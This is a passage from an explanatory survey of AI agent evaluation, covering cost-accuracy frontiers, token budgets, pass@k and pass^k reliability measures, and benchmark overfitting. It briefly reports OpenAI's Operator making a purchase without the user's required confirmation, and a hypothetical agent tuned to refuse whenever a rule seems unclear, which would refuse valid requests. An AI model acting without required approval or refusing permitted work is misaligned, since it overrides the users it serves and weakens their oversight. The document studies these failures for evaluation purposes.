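Developers can also consider both accuracy and cost while they design an agent, which Kapoor and colleagues call *joint optimization*. They tried this on HotPotQA, where answering a question requires finding several Wikipedia articles. DSPy, a common programming framework, had improved accuracy by adding worked examples to the prompt, but this adds tokens to every call. The researchers searched for examples that kept accuracy high and used few tokens. With GPT-3.5, this cut the running cost by 53%, and accuracy was slightly higher than with DSPy's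 own methods. With Llama-3-70B, it cut the cost by 41%, but accuracy fell from about 62% to 60%. The search only has to be paid for once, and the savings covered its cost after about 1,350 tasks.

### Evaluating models and evaluating products

*AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes two purposes of evaluation. Model evaluation helps researchers learn which changes to training or architecture improve a model. Researchers have good reasons not to measure cost in dollars, since prices fall over time and large companies can charge less. They can control for the computing power used in training instead. Downstream evaluation helps people choose a model or agent for a product. These people need to know the cost in dollars because they will be paying it.

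Using a substitute for price can be misleading. When Mistral released its Mixtral 8x22B model, it published a chart comparing models by active parameters, the ones a model uses to process each token. The chart made the older Mixtral 8x7B look about as expensive as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B.

The way a benchmark presents its tasks can also distort costs. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about long novels, and it asks all the questions about a novel at once, so the model reads the book only once. Readers usually ask one question at a time, and the model would have to read the book again for each. Retrieving a few relevant passages for each question was roughly as accurate in the researchers' tests. Retrieval costs half as much as reading the whole book on NovelQA, but less than a twentieth as much when questions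 come separately. A company building a chatbot for readers could therefore choose the wrong design even if the benchmark's published costs were all accurate.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a large set of agent benchmarks. The leaderboard, HAL, runs different models and scaffolds in one harness, which records every model call, token and dollar spent. The first study ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, and include tau-bench's airline tasks and a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

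Higher spending rarely produced the best result. The most expensive model tested was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, more often than any other model. It was not necessarily the most accurate, because a frontier includes cheap agents with low scores as well as expensive ones with high scores. Users still have to decide how much accuracy their task requires.

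Scaffolds also had a large effect on cost. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with one called Browser-Use cost $1,577. Princeton University's *HAL* website lists their scores as 42.3% and 40.0%, so the agent that cost nine times as much scored slightly lower. On the airline tasks, two agents tied at 56%, but one cost $42.11 and the other $11.36. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, two agents tied at 9.2%, at costs of $111.11 and $1.74.

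Kapoor and colleagues also ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before acting. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher level produced equal or lower accuracy. The study's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties, so the result shows only that more effort usually did not improve accuracy. Chance may explain some of the declines, since the airline benchmark has only 50 tasks and each one changes accuracy by two percentage points. The high setting for the Anthropic models was also modest, at 4,096 reasoning tokens.

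HAL's dollar figures need some caution, because *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of HAL and one other leaderboard, found that the software had counted a cost twice. The models HAL covers are also getting old, as it has paused adding new ones while its team studies reliability.

Newer benchmarks show similarly large differences. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, the cost of a run ranged from $2.14 for GPT-4.1 Nano to $191 for Claude Opus 5, a factor of 89. Opus 5 came second in accuracy to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used the fewest tokens. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compared scaffolds running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on ten tasks that involved looking for security flaws. OpenCode succeeded on all ten for $8.58, while another scaffold succeeded on five for $49.34. The more expensive scaffold cut off older parts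 of its history, which may have forced the agent to repeat work, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Sometimes the more expensive agent is better, and the buyer has to decide whether the difference is worth paying for. On *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 38 of 75 tasks for $136, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 43 for $354. Both are on the frontier. Sonnet's successes cost about $3.60 each on average, but the five additional successes from Opus cost about $44 each. A hospital might find that worth paying, but a company that can give those five tasks to an employee might not.

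### Performance as a curve over budget

A frontier usually shows each agent as a single point, but an agent's score can depend on when the evaluator stops it. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* argued that evaluators should report a curve showing how success changes with the number of tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains how to plot an agent's success rate against its token budget. The researchers give the agent a large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it first reached its best score. The height of the curve at 1 million tokens, for example, is the share of trials that had succeeded by then. One set of long trials therefore produces scores for every smaller budget. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which may not hold if it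 paces itself according to its budget.

The researchers set limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per trial, depending on the benchmark, and ran five trials per task in each condition. When the conversation became too long for the model, the scaffold replaced older parts with a summary. Agents could submit many answers, and in one of the two conditions they learned whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the upper end of what published evaluations typically allow.

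| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

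The software gains look much smaller than the roughly 25% that AISI reports for going from 1 million to 10 million tokens, mainly because many software evaluations already allow far more than 1 million. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is less certain than it looks, since the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain amounts to between one and two of them.

All of these scores are also based on a lenient rule that counts a trial as a success if any of the agent's submissions is correct, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

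An agent's score also depends on how its token budget is divided among trials. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long trial with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Ten short trials raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67% to 70%. Repairing software takes many steps, so a short trial may run out of tokens before the agent makes much progress. As in the retry example, a user could benefit from the ten trials only if they could identify a correct one.

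Budgets have an especially large effect on *time horizons*, which measure the length of task a model can handle. AISI defines a model's 80% time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so an estimate of how fast AI is progressing can depend on the token budget the evaluator chose.

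The effect is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI has tested this relationship only in cybersecurity and software, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

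Larger budgets can help some models more than others, but in AISI's results they mainly widened newer models' lead over older ones rather than reversing the order. Budgets can also change how one agent's results compare across tasks. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks meant to be suitably difficult for another model. Raising the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours lifted one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541 and changed which of three groups of tasks appeared to be its weakest and which its strongest.

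It is less clear that newer models get more out of each additional token. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance at a given budget has risen over time and that models can use larger budgets before they stop improving, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues likewise attribute most of the progress between generations to solving harder tasks more consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks.

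### When the evaluator wants the ceiling

Safety evaluators may object that cost is irrelevant. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, they want to know, even if the attack is expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argues similarly that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a decision about its risks. In about 8% of AISI's tasks, the first success came only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

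This is a good argument against low limits, but every test has some limit, and the evaluator still has to report it. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A curve that has flattened is better evidence of a ceiling, although a different scaffold might raise that ceiling. Cost also affects who could use a dangerous ability. McFadyen and colleagues suggest treating high-cost results as evidence about well-funded attackers and low-cost results as evidence about everyone else.

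A single long trial may not be expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average trial cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. In these tests, each doubling of the budget raised the score by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost twice as much as the last, and it is expensive to find the budget at which scores stop rising.

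### Choosing a measure of cost

Dollar cost is the most useful measure for buyers, but prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts next to dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the results with current prices. They built a small website that does the recalculation. Price changes matter less when comparing agents that use the same model. Nearly all the cost of both LATS and warming came from GPT-4, so a discount on GPT-4 would barely change the ratio of their costs.

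To recalculate the cost of a trial, a reader needs separate counts of uncached input, cached input and output tokens. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and stored, and providers charge less for it. This affects the cost of agents because they send the growing conversation back to the model at every step. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, a trial with 980,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $5.40 with no caching, but $1.35 if 900,000 of the input tokens were cached.

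Token counts don't change when prices do, and they work well for tracing one model's curve. They are less suitable for comparing models, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model usually takes more computing power than one from a small model. *OfficePrism* (2026) adds that its harnesses count steps and tokens differently, so its comparisons between them are only indicative.

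The choice between tokens and dollars can change which models look efficient. In HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens in three of eight benchmarks but for dollars in only one, because its tokens were expensive. Large differences in token counts can still be informative. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Differences in how the two models divide text into tokens are unlikely to account for a threefold gap.

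Time matters most when a person is waiting. On CRM-Agent-Bench, the fastest model spent an average of 5.9 seconds on model calls but tied for the lowest accuracy, at 64.3%. The second fastest averaged 6.7 seconds and scored 79.6%. Time is hard to measure fairly because it depends on the provider's servers as well as the agent. HAL runs so many trials at once that providers sometimes delay its requests, and its team warns that the resulting times may not represent ordinary use.

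Since these measures can disagree, the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting each one before combining them. Otherwise, an agent might appear to save money when it has only moved the expense, for example from tokens to paid tools. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) also keeps cost separate from its proposed performance score. Even a dollar figure may be incomplete, as in HealthAgentBench, which leaves out the cost of grading, computers and discarded attempts.

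Another option is to combine cost and accuracy into *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The security company Irregular proposed this measure for judging whether a cyberattack would be economically feasible. In the retry example, the cost per success is $0.175 / 0.875 = $0.20, compared with about $1.70 for the elaborate agent. The retry agent's figure stays at $0.20 however many tries it gets, because every try has the same chance of success.

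For longer trials, AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. This happens because an agent with a very small budget spends money but rarely finishes, while at very large budgets most of the trials still running have already gone wrong, and extra tokens only add to the cost. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for someone who wants to spend efficiently, but an evaluator who wants to measure the most an agent can achieve has to go past it.

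Cost per success can also favor agents that rarely succeed. An agent that solves 1% of tasks at $0.001 per attempt has a cost per success of $0.10, half that of the retry agent. The measure also excludes the cost of finding and repairing the failures.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows that models' cost rankings depend on how success is defined. It ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each, and calculated both the cost per successful trial and the total cost divided by the number of tasks that a model solved in all 20 trials. GPT-5.6-sol was the cheapest model on the first measure, at $0.127, but third on the second. GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. A company that can discard failed attempts might choose GPT-5.6-sol, while one that needs the same task done correctly every time might prefer Astra.

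## Reliability across repeated attempts

Two measures describe how an agent performs over repeated attempts at a task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. With a single attempt, both equal accuracy.

### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Two agents can both score 80% in different ways. Agent A has a 0.8 chance of success on every task, while Agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

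| | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.9997% | 16.8% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A is the better choice when failures are harmless and easy to detect, as in a search for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Agent B is better for unattended work if its owner can find out which tasks it fails. For example, an airline that learns B handles seat changes but not group bookings can send the group bookings to its staff. With A, any request can fail, so the airline can't tell in advance which ones its staff should handle.

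Consistency does not reduce the total number of failures. Over 1,000 different requests, each agent fails about 200 times. If eight customers each bring a randomly chosen task, either agent has about a 17% chance of completing all eight. The agents differ only when the same task is repeated.

### Estimating the measures from a set of trials

To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs *n* trials of each task, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials, then

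pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first ratio is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the correct value is 16.8%. The estimates average 16.8% over many repetitions because the agent sometimes gets nine successes, for an estimate of 20%, or ten, for an estimate of 100%. The estimate for one task is therefore very noisy, and only an average over many tasks is informative. *AgentWorld* (2026) incorrectly describes the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

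*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, straight into the formula for independent trials underestimates pass@k. The same method overestimates pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the 507 business tasks (8.7%) in all 20 trials, but this method puts its pass^20 at 11.75%. A task with 19 successes out of 20 still adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a solved task, to the total.

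### Repeated trials on agent benchmarks

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench in 2024, arguing that agents used for customer service must behave the same way every time. GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks, so its consistency was between that of agents A and B.

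Some of the variation came from the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the customer worded the same request differently in each trial. A low pass^k on tau-bench can therefore mean that the agent is erratic or sensitive to wording.

Two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, resemble the invented agents A and B, respectively. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents engineering tasks in unfamiliar code and ran each task five times. Opus earned full credit in 26.6% of its trials and Astra in 23.4%. Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra earned it all five times on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus.

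An agent can have a stable benchmark score but inconsistent results on individual tasks. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score from run to run, but its results on individual tasks varied the most. These variations cancelled out in the average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that one agent, running Claude Sonnet, passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them every time. With one attempt per task, an evaluator could not have told which passes were repeatable.

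Pass@k can also hide large differences between models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 long chains of calls to business software. With five attempts, the weakest model solved 85.4% of tasks at least once, and the strongest solved 92.3%. But the share of tasks solved in all five attempts ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Neither measure shows whether an agent gives warning before it fails, or how much damage the failure causes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) borrows a broader definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

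An agent can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. An agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases is inconsistent. One that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust to wording. One that reports 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time is badly calibrated. Two file-management agents that both fail 20% of the time can also differ in how much harm they do, if one puts documents in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes them.

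The study measures the four dimensions with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer run |
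| | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
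| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, with trials grouped by confidence |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher confidence rating than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

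Agent A would score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 for outcome consistency, and agent B would score 1. With only five runs per task, A's expected score is 0.49, because a few runs often agree by chance. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic.

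### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 tau-bench airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched its transcript for violations.

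Consistency was low, and agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less.

*Robustness* depended mostly on wording. Paraphrasing did little harm to most of the leading models on the airline tasks, but it sharply lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can lead to a very different web search. Nearly all models coped well with faults and format changes, but the fault test was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. According to the study's pseudocode, this means a fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls.

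Under *predictability*, newer models' average confidence came closer to their actual success rate, especially for Claude models. However, an agent that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the mistakes. Newer models also got better at telling which tasks they had failed on the airline benchmark, but not noticeably on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, models' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which results to accept, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better.

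*Safety* clearly improved. The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy rose rapidly over 24 months while reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. The pattern held when the researchers added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models after their first draft. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

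The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends heavily on how reliability is scored. An agent that consistently fails a task gets the same outcome consistency score as one that consistently succeeds. The least accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard succeeded 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents. Its overall reliability was 0.69, which left better agents little room to score higher. The top agent, with 74.6% accuracy and 0.87 reliability, closed 70% of the weakest agent's gap to perfect accuracy and 58% of its gap to perfect reliability. Measured this way, the difference between the accuracy and reliability gains is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

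The settings may also have favored older models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models do not allow this, so those ran at their providers' default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, and some of their inconsistency may come from this extra randomness. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and results differed a lot between them. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other.

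Pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure, suggests faster progress. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, accuracy rose from 46.3% with GPT-5.2 to 58.3% with GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, while pass^20 rose from 11.75% to 46.9%. On *APIFlow-Bench*, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points when the benchmark required five successes instead of one, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 26.3.

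There is good evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy in how well agents' confidence ratings identify individual failures, and in how consistent agents are on open-ended tasks such as GAIA's. The evidence is weaker for agents' ability to repeat their successes. Some recent models have improved greatly at this, but others have not. Kimi-K3, for example, solved 93.9% of the business tasks at least once in 20 trials, the highest share of any model, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 (its pass^20).

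### Humanity's First Exam

Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers used single questions rather than agent tasks so that tools and scaffolds would not affect the results.

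Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam groups its prompts into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

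Much of the top models' drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right 88.5% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. But the results show that a model scoring 97% can still fail in ways that users would notice. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

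### Whether retries or human review are enough

For some work, inconsistency hardly matters if an agent can try again, and variety can even be useful. A brainstorming tool, for example, would be nearly useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

But even with a way to recognize success, retrying helps only if an agent that fails a task sometimes succeeds on another attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each data-analysis task. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means that it solved any task it solved once in all three attempts, so retrying gained it nothing. On another type, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they made every decision correctly in all three attempts, and the paper reports that their failures recurred.

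Many actions, such as sending a payment, also cannot be repeated safely. Yao and colleagues ruled out methods that learn from a failed attempt, because a customer service agent has only one chance with each customer.

Human review is a stronger answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept that it makes unreliable agents useful, and they credit it for the wide adoption of coding assistants. A programmer can read each suggestion and reject the bad ones. But review takes time, and unpredictable failures make it take longer. If agent B's owner knows which tasks it fails, a reviewer can concentrate on those. Agent A's reviewer has to check everything unless A's confidence ratings identify its mistakes, and the airline results suggest that most models' ratings would not.

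Review also has to happen before the agent acts. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without its user's required confirmation. The safeguard failed because it depended on the agent to ask. Software that blocks every payment until a person approves it would be safer, though it would make the agent somewhat less independent.

Accuracy may also become so high that the pattern of failures stops mattering, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study's first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the ways they could be wrong. They think high-stakes work without supervision would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, or between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. They calculate that a straight-line projection of their trend would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they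 doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their experiments did not test that expectation. Even a perfect score on their 26 airline tasks, with five runs of each, could not distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails once in 100,000.

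## Narrow environments and overfitting

An agent that passes a benchmark every time may still do badly elsewhere, either because its developers tuned it to that benchmark's tasks or because the benchmark leaves out the difficulties of real work.

*Overfitting* to a benchmark means relying on patterns in its tasks that do not hold in the work the benchmark represents. Suppose a developer reads tau-bench transcripts and notices that many airline customers ask for something the policy forbids. The developer tells the agent to refuse whenever a rule seems unclear, and its score rises. A real airline gets a different mix of requests, so the agent would refuse valid ones. The agent has overfit without seeing the benchmark's answers, whereas *contamination* means that an agent has encountered the test tasks or their answers, in training or during the test.

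In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues call overfitting a much more serious problem for agents than training data contamination. Agent benchmarks tend to have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the scaffold. In principle, an agent that looked up each task's solution in a table would score 100% on many benchmarks. Anyone who read the code would spot the table, but subtler forms of overfitting are hard to detect.

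Overfitting can also happen while a developer trains the model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. Models now learn from large collections of such tasks, and some evaluation platforms are also used for training. Training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark may teach a real skill. It becomes overfitting if the gains do not carry over to other work, and only a different test can show whether they do.

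### Levels of generality

A *holdout set* consists of tasks that developers cannot see while they build their agents. How much these tasks should differ from the public ones depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes four levels of generality and recommends that the holdout tasks differ more from the public ones as generality increases. Its July 2024 survey of 17 agent benchmarks found that most did not meet this standard.

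| Level | What the benchmark measures | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Distribution-specific | One task with a fixed mix of problems, such as US grade-school mathematics | New problems from the same mix | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights or resolving GitHub issues | Problems from a different mix, such as bookings on a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
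| Domain-general | Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in several domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, and seven had no holdout and no stated plan to add one. Kapoor and colleagues were lenient in one respect, since they gave credit to developers who only said they planned to create a holdout. However, they often had to guess which level a benchmark was meant for, and if they placed one too high, they judged it too strictly.

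A higher level is not always better. An airline choosing an agent for its own booking system does not need one that can also repair software. The airline does need to test the agent on new customers, and on changed fares and rules if it plans to keep the agent for years.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) shows how a holdout can work. Agents try to improve a language model by choosing its training data. While they work, they see detailed results on one set of tests, but their final score comes from a second set that targets the same abilities and shares no items with the first. For programming, the second set is a separate benchmark. The evaluators run the second set only after the agent has finished, and they report the scores from both sets.

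A lower score on the holdout than on the public tasks doesn't prove overfitting, because the holdout may be harder. Comparing agents can help distinguish the two explanations. If one agent scores 70% on the public tasks and 68% on the holdout, while another scores 80% and 60%, the first agent's results suggest that the two sets are about equally hard. Overfitting is then a likely explanation for the second agent's 20-point drop.

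Researchers have started to test single agents across several domains. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) combines coding, search, tool use and reasoning tasks from seven existing datasets. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the agents to each benchmark. These tests show whether one agent can do several kinds of work, but their domains are public, so a developer could still prepare for them. A holdout at the fully general level would need a domain that the developer did not know about.

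### An agent built around WebArena

In WebArena, agents carry out 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and the programming site GitLab. One task is to find all US international airports within 60 km of Niagara Falls. In mid-2024 an agent called STeP led the leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than double that of the best agent in WebArena's original paper and over ten points ahead of the second-place agent.

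Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written rules for the specific tasks in WebArena. Several tasks, for example, require the agent to open a Reddit user's profile, which STeP did by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This rule works on WebArena's copy of Reddit but would fail if the real site changed how it forms addresses. Such risks add up, so if a task needs 24 rules and each has an independent 98% chance of still working, the chance that all work is 62%.

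STeP's developers wanted to build an agent from reusable rules for tasks known in advance, which is a legitimate aim. A company with a few stable web forms might want such an agent. But someone reading the leaderboard could mistake STeP's 35.8% accuracy for its chance of succeeding on an unfamiliar website. WebArena had no holdout set of altered sites or new tasks that could have corrected this impression. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP's accuracy to be drastically lower on unseen sites, but they did not measure it.

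### What simulated environments leave out

Even an agent not fitted to a benchmark can score well because the environment is simple. Copying a modern website takes a lot of work, so developers copy only a few. AppWorld has nine simulated apps for its 750 tasks, and WorkBench has five databases for 690 office requests, according to *ShellBench* (2026). An agent on the real web meets unfamiliar layouts, pop-ups, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that sites use to keep bots out). The web also keeps changing. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark based on saved copies of real websites. Within two years, 47% of the tasks had become impossible or had outdated solutions.

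Simulated tasks also tend to have one correct ending, as in tau-bench, because a program can check it easily, whereas everyday requests often have many. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding a bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking. Many bags would qualify, and the list changes with prices and stock.

Benchmark instructions have to mention nearly everything the grader will check, or a good agent could fail unfairly. Real users leave out what they take for granted or have not thought of. In one EverydayBench task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rentals and asks for a quick check of the market. The user also needs to know whether local rules allow such rentals, because otherwise the plan could fail. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not look up the rules.

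Most benchmarks give the agent nobody to consult. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that GitHub issues and pull requests often involve long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A SWE-bench agent can't ask the person who reported a bug what they meant, or revise its patch after a comment. This can make agents look worse than they would be in practice. *AI Agents That Matter* cites an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

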